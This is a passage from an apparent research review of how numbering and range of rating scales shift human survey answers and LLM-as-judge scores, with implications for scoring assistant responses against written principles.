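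A third experiment removed that motive by asking 22 students about a stranger, whom they had no reason to flatter. They read his answer to a survey question about his health and estimated how often he had seen a doctor in the past month. When he had rated his satisfaction as 1 on a scale of 0 to 10, the average estimate was 1.0 visits. When he had chosen −4 on a scale of −5 to +5, which is the same step, the average was 2.2. A similar question about failed exams gave averages of 0.91 and 1.73. The sample was tiny, but the result supports the explanation based on meaning.

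The distinction matters for language models because pride isn't a factor when a judge scores somebody else's text, but the judge still interprets the numbers and the words together, as the students did. The third experiment also suggests that developers can misread a judge's scores, because a −4 looks worse than a 1 even when both are one step from the bottom of their scales.

### Repetitions with other questions

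The success ladder was ambiguous, so other researchers tried questions whose two ends were clearly opposites. *Between two minds* (Bottoni and Aizpurua, 2025) describes a 1995 experiment in which O'Muircheartaigh and colleagues asked how entertaining television adverts were compared with the programmes, on a scale from "much less" to "much more". Negative numbers still moved answers towards the high end.

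This replication confirms the effect but weakens the original explanation. "Much less" already means the opposite of "much more", so the negative numbers could not have changed its meaning from the absence of something to its opposite. Perhaps a minus sign also makes an answer look more extreme than a positive number at the same step would.

In *Color, Labels, and Interpretive Heuristics for Response Scales*, Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad (2007) varied the numbers on unipolar frequency scales and bipolar favourability scales in two web surveys. On both kinds of scale, answers were more positive when the seven points were numbered −3 to +3 than when they were numbered 1 to 7. Tourangeau and colleagues proposed that people rely on words first, then on numbers, and on visual features such as colour only when the words and numbers leave them unsure.

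If words take precedence over numbers, labelling every point on a scale should stop its numbers from affecting answers. The evidence conflicts. Toepoel and Dillman (2008), in *Words, Numbers and Visual Heuristics in Web Surveys*, asked members of a Dutch panel how satisfied they were with themselves, their families and other people. Numbering the five points −2 to 2 instead of 1 to 5 changed the answers even when every point had a label. But the journal version, *Words, numbers, and visual heuristics in web surveys*, reports the effect only for scales where just the endpoints had labels.

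Negative numbers can also affect ratings of other people's work. In a pilot at the University of Maribor in Slovenia, Dobrovoljc, Jerebic and colleagues had two comparable groups of students evaluate teaching, one on a unipolar scale and the other on a bipolar scale. For most questions, ratings clustered more at the top of the bipolar scale than at the top of the unipolar one.

Renumbering a scale can change people's answers even when none of the numbers are negative. Pew Research Center's *On a scale from 1 to 10* reports a 2017 telephone survey in which people in France, Germany and the United Kingdom placed themselves on a left-right scale numbered either 0 to 6 or 1 to 7. More people placed themselves on the left when the scale ran from 1 to 7. In France and Germany the most common answer was 3 on both scales, although 3 is the centre of the 0 to 6 scale and left of centre on the 1 to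 7 scale.

People may look for the middle of a scale by halving the top number. This works on a scale of 0 to 6, where the midpoint is 3. On a scale of 1 to 7, half the top number is 3.5, so some people who want the middle choose 3 instead of 4. The same shortcut would fail on a scale of 1 to 5, where half of 5 is 2.5 and the midpoint is 3. Scales centred on 0 avoid this problem because their midpoint is obvious.

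### A shift in the opposite direction

Bottoni and Aizpurua expected negative numbers to push answers upwards again. Their data came from face-to-face interviews with 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain in 2015. Interviewers asked five questions about the impact of climate change, and each person answered on a scale of either 0 to 10 or −5 to +5, with the ends labelled "extremely negative" and "extremely positive".

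People gave lower answers on the −5 to +5 scale than on the 0 to 10 scale. On the question about people in the world, 82% of those with the −5 to +5 scale chose a number below the midpoint, compared with 71% of those with the 0 to 10 scale. The converted averages were 2.56 and 3.19. The other four questions showed the same pattern, with gaps of 8 to 11 percentage points. The direction was also the same within each country, except that British people's average for the impact on them personally hardly differed between the scales.

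The averages shifted by a modest 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. A standard quality check did not reveal the shifts, because in each country people's answers to the five questions were about equally consistent with one another on both scales. A developer who checked only the consistency of a judge's scores could likewise miss a shift in their level.

Bottoni and Aizpurua suggest that people used the negative numbers to express how serious they consider climate change. They also found that fewer people chose the midpoint when it was numbered 0. A 5 out of 10 can seem like a moderate view, while a 0 on a scale with negative numbers may suggest that climate change has no impact.

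A visible 0 may make people decide which side of it they are on, which would reconcile the German and the later results. Most Germans thought they had been fairly successful, so they would have moved up from the middle, whereas most people in the climate survey expected harm and would have moved down. The Dutch panel's satisfaction ratings would fit this account too, as people are usually satisfied with their friends and families. The television experiment is harder to explain this way, because many people presumably find adverts less entertaining than programmes, yet the negative numbers moved their answers up. The direction of the effect evidently depends on the question, so a developer could not safely correct for it by adding a constant.

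### Sixteen scales for the same texts

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, ran a much larger test on language models. They chose two bipolar attributes, political leaning and sentiment, and one unipolar attribute, toxicity, all of which social scientists often ask models to score. The texts were 1,700 sentences from American news articles, 5,000 film reviews and 5,000 comments from news sites.

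Each model scored every text on 16 scales. Eight came from combining four lengths with two kinds of numbering, *unsigned* (no negative numbers) and *signed* (centred on 0):

| Whole numbers in the range | Unsigned | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 to 3 | −1 to +1 |
| 5 | 1 to 5 | −2 to +2 |
| 11 | 0 to 10 | −5 to +5 |
| 21 | 0 to 20 | −10 to +10 |

Each of these eight scales had one version that allowed only whole numbers and another that also allowed fractions. The shorter unsigned scales start at 1 and the longer ones at 0, but all have an exact midpoint.

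The five models were GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash, each at its lowest level of reasoning. Jo and colleagues compared only pairs of scales that differ in one feature. For example, they compared −2 to +2 in whole numbers with 1 to 5 in whole numbers, and also with −2 to +2 in fractions. Of the 40 pairs, 8 differ in format, 24 in length and 8 in sign.

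They normalised every score to run from 0 to 1 and calculated two quantities for each pair:

average shift = average over all texts of |normalised score on scale A − normalised score on scale B|

category change = share of texts that land in a different third of the range

For toxicity, the three thirds of the scale stand for "not toxic", "moderately toxic" and "extremely toxic". A comment can change category when its score moves only slightly, as from 0.30 to 0.36, and stay in the same category when its score moves much further, as from 0.70 to 0.95.

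Averaged over models, tasks and prompts, the results were:

| Feature that differs | Average shift | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Length | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Sign | 0.085 | 20.3% |

A typical change of scale therefore moved a score by about a tenth of the range, and about one text in five changed category. Jo and colleagues don't report how far scores move when a model rates the same text twice on the same scale. The three open models ran with settings that make their answers vary from run to run, so some of the movement may be random.

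Some of it is also rounding. Suppose a model's fractional scores spread evenly over the range, and a whole-number scale with k points forces each one to the nearest permitted score. The average shift is then:

1 / [4(k − 1)]

This gives 0.125 for three points and 0.0125 for 21. Jo and colleagues measured shifts of 0.146 and 0.078 when they changed the format. Rounding could account for most of the first shift but less than a fifth of the second, so on long scales the models must have been doing something other than rounding the same judgement.

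The effect of changing a scale's length is also hard to interpret, because on the whole-number scales the labels changed along with the number of points. The three-point scale for political leaning ran from "left" to "right", and the five-point scale ran from "far left" to "far right". On the unsigned versions, a model that follows the labels and rates a sentence "left" both times gives it a 1 out of 3 and then a 2 out of 5. The normalised score rises from 0 to 0.25 although the verdict is the same. This may help explain why changes of length moved scores by 0.128 on whole-number scales but by 0.068 on scales that allowed fractions.

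Comparisons of sign better isolate the effect of the numbers, because the number of points and the labels stay the same. Changing the sign moved 24.4% of texts into a different category when fractions were allowed and 16.3% when they were not. The longer whole-number scales had labels on some of the points between the ends and the middle, which might have made the models rely less on the numbers. That would match the order of importance that Tourangeau and colleagues proposed for people, but the difference could also come from the whole-number format itself.

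### Zero as "not toxic"

The task accounted for 58.9% of the variation in category changes, and the choice of model for 1.3%. Depending on which feature changed, 8% to 10% of the film reviews moved to another category, compared with 13% to 15% of the political sentences and 29% to 40% of the comments scored for toxicity. A developer whose results change category in this way would probably gain little by switching to another of these five models.

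Toxicity scores were especially sensitive to whether the scale included negative numbers. On scales that allowed fractions, the models put 12% to 22% of comments in the highest category when the numbers were unsigned and 47% to 52% when they were signed. Ordinary randomness cannot explain such a large shift in one direction. Jo and colleagues infer that the models tended to treat 0 as "not toxic" on the signed scales, although the lowest number was supposed to mean that.

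A comment with half the maximum toxicity illustrates the effect. On a scale of 0 to 10 it should get a 5, which normalises to 0.5 and counts as moderately toxic. On a scale of −5 to +5, a judge that takes 0 to mean "not toxic" has only the upper half left for degrees of toxicity, so it gives the comment +2.5. This normalises to 0.75, which counts as extremely toxic. If s is the toxicity of a comment, from 0 to 1, such a judge produces:

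normalised score = 0.5 + s/2

The result exceeds the upper boundary of 2/3 when s exceeds 1/3. A comment would then need just over a third of the maximum toxicity to reach the top category, whereas an unsigned scale would require more than two-thirds. A harmless comment would get 0.5 and count as moderately toxic.

The prompt defined the lowest score as no toxicity and described distance from that score as greater toxicity. Even so, many of the scores apparently followed the usual meaning of a negative number.

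The result closely resembles the German one. Success and toxicity are both things a person or text can have more or less of, and in both cases a scale with negative numbers moved "none" from the bottom towards the middle. Pride cannot explain the models' scores, so these scores also lend some support to the explanation based on meaning, although a language model and a person could arrive at the same pattern in different ways. Toxicity was the only unipolar attribute in the experiment, and Jo and colleagues acknowledge that some other difference between the tasks might explain the result.

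A judge that followed the formula above for every comment would still rank the comments correctly, so the shift would affect which responses meet a fixed pass mark but not which response in a pair is preferred. If the judge treated 0 as "none" for some texts and as "moderate" for others, the ranking would also become less accurate.

### More criteria and more reasoning

Jo and colleagues tested whether a more detailed prompt would fix the problem by adding a rubric, a list of dimensions, to the basic prompt. For toxicity, the dimensions were hate and harassment, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats, each with examples of what counts as low, middle and high. The model scored each dimension on the scale in use and then gave an overall score. The comparison used only the overall score.

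The test was designed to distinguish two reasons the scale might affect scores. The models might have trouble deciding what counts as toxic, or they might have trouble turning their judgment of a text into a number. Explicit criteria should make scores steadier in the first case but would not help in the second. The second difficulty belongs to the mapping step in the four-step account of how people answer survey questions.

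The added criteria made almost no difference. For each of the three features, the average results with and without them differed by no more than 0.007 on both measures. This suggests that the mapping step causes the problem. Other rubrics might still help, because these criteria described low, middle and high evidence for each dimension but not what separates, say, a 6 from a 7 overall.

Jo and colleagues reran the three open models at higher levels of reasoning, which helped slightly. From the lowest level to the highest, the share of texts that changed category fell by 2.6 percentage points for changes of sign and 1.1 points for changes of format. For changes of length, the average share stayed the same, though it rose from 19.1% to 22.0% for Qwen3.8 27B.

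### The middle third and the human labels

The models put 44% to 67% of the political sentences in the middle third of the range, depending on the scale, while 19% of the human labels that came with the sentences are in the centre. We cannot conclude from this comparison that language models avoid taking sides.

Each sentence's political label comes from the news outlet that published it. A sentence from a left-leaning outlet is labeled "left" even if it reports the date of an election or isn't about politics, so a model that calls such a sentence neutral is probably right. The prompt also required the models to use the midpoint whenever the evidence was absent, balanced, mixed or unclear. These instructions should produce a high share of midpoint scores, and the score doesn't show which of the four reasons applied. Survey researchers found the same ambiguity in "neither agree nor disagree",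 though here it is a deliberate part of the prompt.

Jo and colleagues do not treat any of the human labels as the truth. The human raters' instructions are not fully documented and may differ from those in the prompts, and the political labels are categories, which are hard to compare with scores. The toxicity labels record the share of raters who called a comment toxic, so a mild insult that every rater called toxic gets a higher value than a vicious remark that only half did.

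The labels for film reviews are the easiest to interpret, because 20 people rated each review from −4 to 4. On these reviews, the models used the middle third of the scale slightly less often than people did, so they have no general preference for the middle. Their scores put the reviews in nearly the same order as the human ratings, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 across all models, prompts and scales. The lowest correlations came from the three-point whole-number scales, which can distinguish only three groups of reviews. For toxicity the correlations were only 0.24 to 0.38, though the mismatch between intensity and share of raters makes it hard to tell how much the models contributed to the low correlations.

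### Principles that fit a signed scale and principles that don't

Jo and colleagues asked models to describe texts, not to check them against a rule, so we can only infer how their results apply to written principles. Some principles are closer to toxicity, even though a scale from "violates" to "complies" looks bipolar because the two words are opposites. If a principle says the assistant should not insult the user, a response can contain more or fewer insults, but it can't do better than none. The principle on admitting uncertainty is less clear-cut, because a response can break it, have no occasion to apply it, or apply it unusually well.

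Published scales for principles include both unipolar and signed ones. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests whether a model keeps to its assigned role, uses a unipolar scale of violation. After each turn, a judge decides whether the model upheld a principle, partly deviated from it or clearly breached it, so a response with nothing wrong gets the best score. *Constitutional Adherence* describes an audit that scores 15 dimensions on a signed scale from −3 to +3. A 0 means either that the conversation did not involve the dimension or that the model's behaviour was competent but unremarkable.

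Three answers show how the two forms could diverge for the principle on uncertainty. The scores are hypothetical.

| Answer | Scale of violation | Signed scale |
|---|---|---|
| "56", to the question of what seven times eight is | upheld | 0 |
| A flat "yes" to taking melatonin every night for years | clear breach | −3 |
| An answer on melatonin that explains which evidence is missing | upheld | +3 |

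The scale of violation gives the first and third answers the same score, although only the third shows skill at handling uncertainty. The signed scale separates them, but it could create a bad incentive in training. If the assistant also wrote "56, though I could be mistaken", a judge might give that answer +1 for showing a little humility, while the plain answer gets 0. Training on that pair would teach the assistant to hedge about multiplication.

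Averages are also hard to read when 0 can mean either "not engaged" or "unremarkable". If eight of ten conversations never engage a dimension and the other two score +3, the average is 0.6. Six conversations at +1 and four at 0 give the same average, but in that case the model was slightly better than unremarkable most of the time. Recording "not engaged" separately would distinguish the two cases.

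The toxicity result suggests a more specific risk for prohibitions, such as the one on insults. A judge could reasonably give an insult-free response +3, because it complies completely, or 0, because nothing noteworthy happened. On a normalised scale these are 1 and 0.5. A judge that alternated between the two would add noise to the scores of insult-free responses, which make up most of the training data. Rating the degree of violation on a scale without negative numbers, where the lowest number means "no violation", would leave less room for this confusion and follow Jo and colleagues' advice for unipolar attributes. The developer would then have to reverse the scores before using them as rewards.

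Schwarz and colleagues also consider where most answers will fall. If most people have had more success than failure, a scale of −5 to +5 leaves them only the upper half to choose from. Similarly, if nearly all of an assistant's responses comply with a principle and the judge reserves negative numbers for violations, an eleven-point scale has only six usable scores for most responses. More responses will then tie, which leaves fewer training pairs. The negative half would be more useful when violations are common and vary in severity.

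A developer can test a principle by keeping the wording of the rubric fixed and changing only the numbers. In the melatonin prompt, "5 = fully complies" would become "+2 = fully complies", and "3 = partly complies" would become "0 = partly complies". The judge would score the same responses several times on each version, so that the developer could subtract ordinary randomness. The developer would look especially at responses like "56", to which the principle hardly applies. The judge has good reason to give these a 5 on the first version, but on the second it may give them a 0, even though the words next to the 0 don't describe them.

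## Twelve people and six models on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100

Jo and colleagues showed that changing a scale changes a judge's scores, but they did not show which scale brings those scores closest to people's. Li and colleagues had people and judges score the same texts on the same scales, and reported in January 2026 that the two groups agreed most closely on a scale of 0 to 5.

The 150 items came from six existing tests of language models, 25 from each. Twelve graduate students, six women and six men, scored every item on all three scales. They used the scales in random order, about a week or more apart, so that they would be less likely to remember their earlier scores. Six models scored the same items: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral 7B. None of the models reasoned before answering, and all are well behind the best models of late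 2026. Both the students and the models could give fractional scores on every scale.

For each item, Li and colleagues averaged the twelve people's scores and, separately, the six models' scores. The intraclass correlation for absolute agreement between the two averages was 0.853 on the scale of 0 to 5, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100.

The average distance between people and judges was 11.1% of the range on the scale of 0 to 5, 12.2% on 0 to 10 and 11.5% on 0 to 100. On the scale of 0 to 5, the judges' average was typically off by a little over half a point. The best and worst scales differed by only about one percent of the range.

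### Results for each task and each judge

The pooled figures combine tasks on which agreement was very different.

| Test | What the raters score | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are in meaning | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| MoralChoice | the moral quality of a decision | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen | how toxic a text is | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
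| SummEval | the quality of a news summary | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | how truthful an answer is | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | the quality of answers in a two-turn conversation | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The scale of 0 to 5 came first on four of the six tests. The scale of 0 to 100 came first on STS-B, and the scale of 0 to 10 came first on MT-Bench. By average distance, the 0 to 5 scale did slightly less well, because people and judges were closest on SummEval with the 0 to 100 scale. On both measures, the task mattered far more than the scale.

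Part of the weakness on SummEval may come from asking for one overall score, which mixes qualities that judges don't assess equally well. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports results for each quality of a summary separately. Seven judges' correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.55 to 0.75 for factual consistency but only from 0.40 to 0.54 for relevance.

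The choice of judge also mattered more than the scale. On the scale of 0 to 5, agreement with people ranged from 0.596 for Mistral to 0.816 for GPT-4o, more than four times the gap between the best and worst scales. GPT-4o, Qwen and DeepSeek agreed with people most on 0 to 5, and Llama did equally well on 0 to 5 and 0 to 100. Gemini and Mistral agreed with people most on 0 to 100, though Gemini's margin was only 0.002. No single judge did as well as the average of all six, presumably because some of their errors cancelled out.

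### Moral decisions

MoralChoice comes closest to scoring a response against a written principle. Each item describes a dilemma and a decision, and raters consider whether the decision is morally sound and well reasoned, fits widely shared values and accounts for trade-offs. In one item, a soldier faces a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again, and the decision is "I refuse to kill the enemy combatant." People gave it an average of 4.03 out of 5, and the judges' score was 4.00.

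Li and colleagues call agreement on MoralChoice more moderate than on STS-B and ToxiGen, but their results show higher agreement on MoralChoice than on ToxiGen on all three scales. The models also scored consistently when the scale changed. They scored the complete tests, 5,497 items in total, and Li and colleagues compared each model's normalised scores across the three scales. The average intraclass correlation was 0.958 for MoralChoice and 0.740 for MT-Bench.

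These results are encouraging for developers who use judges to apply principles, but the task was easier than theirs in two ways. The prompt mentions "generally acceptable ethical principles" without stating any, so a judge could rely on common moral opinion. A developer's principle may be more specific, or may require something most people wouldn't think of. The decisions were also very short. One like "I do not drug the criminal" contains no reasoning to assess, and is too short to follow a principle in one place and break it in another.

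Agreement was poor on every scale for MT-Bench, which contains longer answers to users' requests that look more like what an assistant writes. Scoring an assistant's responses against a principle involves long answers like these and moral content like that in the other test, so agreement on that task could plausibly fall anywhere between the levels found on the two tests.

### Disagreement hidden by pooling

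Across all 150 items, the six judges seemed to agree closely with one another, with a reliability of 0.944 on the scale of 0 to 5. On individual tests, reliability was above 0.95 for STS-B, ToxiGen and MoralChoice and 0.820 for TruthfulQA, but only 0.632 for MT-Bench and 0.573 for SummEval.

A pooled figure can hide this because raters look more reliable on a varied set of items. In simplified form:

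reliability = variance between items / (variance between items + variance from disagreement)

Suppose the judges disagree equally on two tasks, with a variance of 0.5. On the first task, the responses range from terrible to excellent and have a variance of 4, so the reliability is 4/4.5 = 0.89. On the second, nearly all the responses are decent and have a variance of 0.25, so the reliability is 0.25/0.75 = 0.33. If the two tasks have the same average score and contribute equally many items, the pooled variance between items is 2.125 and the reliability is 2.125/2.625 = 0.81. This pooled figure doesn't show that reliability is low for half of the items.

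Pooling makes the judges look even better if the tasks have different average scores. The judges then get credit for giving most summaries much higher scores than harmless texts get on a toxicity scale, which doesn't help anyone choose between two summaries.

The low figure for SummEval might simply mean that the summaries were all about equally good. But people scored the same 25 summaries with a reliability of 0.930, so they found differences they could agree on. The comparison isn't quite fair, because there were twelve people and only six judges, and an average over more raters is more reliable. If R is the reliability of an average over k raters, the reliability of a single rater is:

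r = R / [k − (k − 1)R]

If the published figures are reliabilities of the panels' averages, this gives a reliability of about 0.53 for one person and 0.18 for one judge. Six people would have reached about 0.87, compared with 0.57 for the six judges. On MT-Bench, six people would have reached about 0.82, compared with 0.63 for the six judges. The single-judge figure is the most relevant one for developers who use one judge to score each response.

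A developer with thirty principles could make the same mistake by pooling the scores for all of them. Judges might agree closely on whether a response contains an insult but hardly at all on whether it respects the user's autonomy, so the developer would need to check agreement separately for each principle.

Agreement among judges was also a poor guide to agreement with people. Pooled over all the items, the judges agreed most with one another (0.950) and least with people on the scale of 0 to 10. Agreement among the judges differed very little between scales, but a developer who chose the scale with the most consistent judges, as the *PersistBench* team did, would have picked 0 to 10. On SummEval, the judges agreed least with one another and most with people on the scale of 0 to 5.

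Judges can agree without being informative if they give nearly everything the same score. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, a 2026 study of 42 judges, describes a few that put almost every item in the top class.

### How firm the result for 0 to 5 is

Raters could use fractions, so this experiment compared the ranges of the scales, not the number of points on them. With one decimal place, a scale of 0 to 5 has 51 possible scores, while a whole-number scale of 0 to 10 has 11. The result is therefore not evidence for a five-point or six-point rubric, or for or against the survey researchers' advice to use about seven points. If most raters used only whole numbers, the scale of 0 to 5 would in effect have had fewer points than the others. The distribution of scores would show whether they did.

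The order of the three scales is also odd, because people and judges agreed least on the middle range, 0 to 10. If agreement consistently rose or fell with the length of the range, 0 to 10 would have come second. Either this range has a particular disadvantage or something else went wrong with it in this experiment.

The reliability of the twelve people's average rating was 0.957 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.941 on the 0 to 10 scale and 0.953 on the 0 to 100 scale. The men's ratings accounted for the dip on the 0 to 10 scale.

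| | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability, six men | 0.904 | 0.836 | 0.898 |
| Reliability, six women | 0.933 | 0.932 | 0.920 |
| Agreement with judges, six men | 0.839 | 0.751 | 0.832 |
| Agreement with judges, six women | 0.831 | 0.805 | 0.818 |

A few men who scored carelessly or unusually on the 0 to 10 scale could have produced much of the overall difference. This explanation has little to do with gender, since any small group of raters could include a few such people. It doesn't account for the whole difference, because the women's agreement with the judges also fell slightly on 0 to 10, although the women were as consistent with one another as on 0 to 5.

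Li and colleagues tested whether randomness in the models' answers could explain the result. They reran Llama and Gemini at four settings of *temperature*, which controls how much a model's answers vary, and 0 to 5 beat 0 to 10 in all eight comparisons. All eight used the same human scores, though, so they are not independent. If people's scores on 0 to 10 were unusually noisy, that scale would do worse in every comparison.

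The reruns also show that a single judge's agreement with people can be unstable. On the scale of 0 to 100, Gemini's agreement was 0.784 at one temperature and 0.704 at another. That difference of 0.080 is larger than the 0.048 between the best and worst scales in the pooled results, although an average of six judges should be steadier than one.

Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals or significance tests for the differences between scales. A rough calculation, which treats each figure as an ordinary correlation over 150 items, gives a 95% interval of about 0.80 to 0.89 for the scale of 0 to 5 and 0.74 to 0.86 for 0 to 10. The overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, because the scales share the same items and raters, so the difference is more certain than the separate intervals suggest. A better test would be to resample the items and raters repeatedly and recalculate the difference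 each time.

The uncertainty is much greater for single tests. With 25 items, the interval around MT-Bench's 0.517 runs from about 0.15 to 0.76, so the apparent advantage of 0 to 10 on that test could easily be chance. The wording may also have differed between scales, because the published MT-Bench prompt labels ranges of scores only for the 0 to 5 scale.

### Later evidence

As of late 2026, no one seems to have directly repeated the experiment with new human raters. Kim and colleagues compare other ranges against 0 to 5, but they have no human ratings, so their results cannot show whether 0 to 5 is the best choice. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026), a paper on correcting judges' scores with human labels, cites Li and colleagues' finding as a reason for caution about its own results, which all come from five-point scales.

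The closest later test, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), compares twelve combinations of prompt and scale, including scales of 1 to 7 and −3 to +3, with human ratings of sentiment and toxicity. The error again depended heavily on the task. On the scale of 1 to 7, the judges' average error exceeded half a point in 3% of the cases for sentiment and 97% for toxicity.

Another 2026 study, *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, used scales of 2, 4, 7 and 10 points with two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On the finer scales, the judges agreed only moderately about individual responses, but the audit's statistical conclusions were the same for both judges and on every scale.

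### One judge on different scales

Li and colleagues ran their judges at a temperature of 1, so the low figure of 0.740 for MT-Bench may partly reflect ordinary variation between runs.

An older paper, *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (Lee, Hong and Thorne, 2024), includes the comparison needed to separate that variation from the effect of the scale. It measured how well a judge's scores matched when the judge rated the same responses repeatedly on one scale and when it rated them on two different scales. The paper reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. The table shows the results for harmlessness, with both models at a temperature of 1.

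| Scores compared | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated scores on 1 to 5 | 0.954 | 0.683 |
| 1 to 5 and 1 to 10 | 0.942 | 0.678 |
| 1 to 5 and five labels from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" | 0.908 | 0.054 |
| Yes or no and 1 to 10 | 0.788 | 0.059 |

For both models, switching from a 1-to-5 scale to a 1-to-10 scale changed the scores barely more than asking again on the same scale. Replacing the numbers with words made Llama much less consistent, and its verbal answers were almost unrelated to its numeric scores.

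When the temperature was lowered to 0.1, Llama's repeated scores on the 1 to 5 scale agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.951, but the agreement between its numeric scores and its verbal answers rose only to 0.254. A judge can therefore score consistently on each of two scales and still give different verdicts on them.

Both models date from 2023, and Lee and colleagues did not compare the models' scores with people's. The gap between the two models suggests that stronger judges convert between scales more reliably, but even GPT-4 Turbo was noticeably less consistent when one of the scales was yes or no.

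### Items with more than one defensible score

All the measures of agreement above use people's average score as the target, which may not be sensible when people disagree. In one of Li and colleagues' moral dilemmas, an undercover agent can prevent a child's kidnapping only by drugging the criminal, and decides not to. People gave this decision an average of 2.43 out of 5, while the judges' score was 0. The people may all have found the decision middling, or they may have split between those who objected to drugging anyone and those who objected to letting the child be kidnapped. If they split, hardly anyone holds the view that the average represents.

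Another disagreement concerns an arithmetic question from MT-Bench. A startup invests $8,000 in its first year and half as much in its second, and the user asks how much it will invest in the third year if it keeps to this strategy. The assistant correctly answers $2,000. People gave the conversation 4.46 and the judges gave it 2.60. The judges' score is hard to defend, though the rubric also counted depth and the answer was brief. Measures of agreement don't distinguish this kind of mistake by a judge from a reasonable difference of opinion.

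*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which a rater may consider several ratings reasonable. Most rating tasks use *forced choice*, in which the rater must pick one option. The alternative is to collect a *response set*, which contains all the options the rater considers reasonable.

Forced choice can make a judge appear to disagree with people when it doesn't. Suppose raters have to say whether the melatonin response, a flat yes followed by a caveat, complies with the principle on admitting uncertainty. Among people, 20% think only "yes" is reasonable, 20% think only "no" is, and 60% could accept either. Suppose the judge's answers over many runs reflect exactly the same mixture of views. When either answer would do, though, people choose "yes" 90% of the time and the judge chooses it 10% of the time. The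 share of "yes" answers is then:

- for people, 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74
- for the judge, 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26

Most people answer yes and the judge usually answers no, although both treat the same answers as reasonable. Conversely, another judge might answer yes 74% of the time because it treats "yes" as the only reasonable answer in those runs, and it would seem to match people perfectly. No amount of forced-choice data can distinguish these cases.

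This can lead developers to pick the wrong judge. Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 real rating tasks. They found that judges chosen by their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse in later uses, such as deciding which outputs to filter out, than judges chosen with response sets.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, shows that the best choice of judge can depend on opinions nobody recorded. People had rated comments as very toxic, toxic, or "not toxic or hard to say". Guerdan and colleagues did not know how many of those who chose the last option would also have accepted "toxic", so they tried several assumptions. If none would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of five judges, and its decisions to allow or remove comments matched people's 61% of the time. If 40% would have,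 Claude's figure fell to 42%, while Mistral Small's rose from 6% to 100%, apparently because it called almost everything toxic. The usual comparison with people's most common answer favoured Claude in both cases.

These experiments involve separate options, so they don't directly explain results on scales with fractions. A rater who considers both a 1 and a 4 reasonable can settle on 2.5, which fits neither reading of the item. People and judges may also compromise differently on different ranges, so changing the scale could change their measured agreement even if everyone's opinion stayed the same. To test this, researchers could ask people for the lowest and highest scores they would accept on each scale.

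Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" option where possible. In their simulations, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three without it. Where the options cannot change, they suggest collecting both a single choice and a response set for a small sample, to learn how people choose when several answers seem reasonable.

A middle option creates disagreements of its own, because raters have to decide when to use it. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests judges that give 0, 0.5 or 1 to an AI agent's use of software tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B gave different scores on 29.7% of the cases, and in about nine-tenths of those, one gave 0.5 and the other gave 1. Converting every 0.5 to a 0 or a 1 would remove the middle option but also lose the record of which cases the judges marked as doubtful.

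## The same judgement on thirteen numeric ranges

Lee and colleagues found that a strong judge gave almost the same verdicts on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. Both ranges are common, so a model's training text must contain many examples of each. Kim and colleagues also tried ranges that hardly anyone uses, such as 0.74 to 1.48, to test how much a judge's scores depend on the scale's endpoints.

In the main experiment, GPT-5-mini answered 2,284 questions and requests from six tests of language models. The same model then scored every answer on 13 numeric ranges. Each score covered correctness, completeness and quality together, and only the minimum and maximum in the prompt changed from one range to the next.

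Kim and colleagues rescaled the scores to 0–100 and compared each one with the same answer's score on the 0–5 scale. Across the other twelve ranges, 14.2% of scores shifted by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. If the judge used only whole numbers on the 0–5 scale, rounding would shift a score by at most 10 points, so the 10-point threshold already excludes most differences due only to rounding.

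The counts for the six tests add up to the following rates.

| Range | Scores that moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 9.6% |
| 0 to 50 | 10.0% |
| 0 to 1000 | 10.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 10.7% |
| −5 to 5 | 11.3% |
| −5 to 2 | 13.8% |
| −3.7 to 8.9 | 14.6% |
| 0 to 1 | 15.6% |
| 3 to 15 | 15.7% |
| −2.35 to 7.85 | 16.1% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 19.4% |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 24.0% |

The size of the numbers hardly mattered, since 0 to 10 and 0 to 1000 gave nearly the same rate. Some of that 10% may be noise. Kim and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to limit random variation, but they don't report how often a score changes when the judge grades the same text twice on the scale of 0 to 5. Noise is less likely to explain the rise from 10% to 24%.

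Few developers would choose a range like 0.74 to 1.48, so the highest rates have little direct relevance to everyday rubrics. The result for 0 to 1 is more useful, because that range is common and changed noticeably more scores than 0 to 10 did.

### Tasks with and without checkable answers

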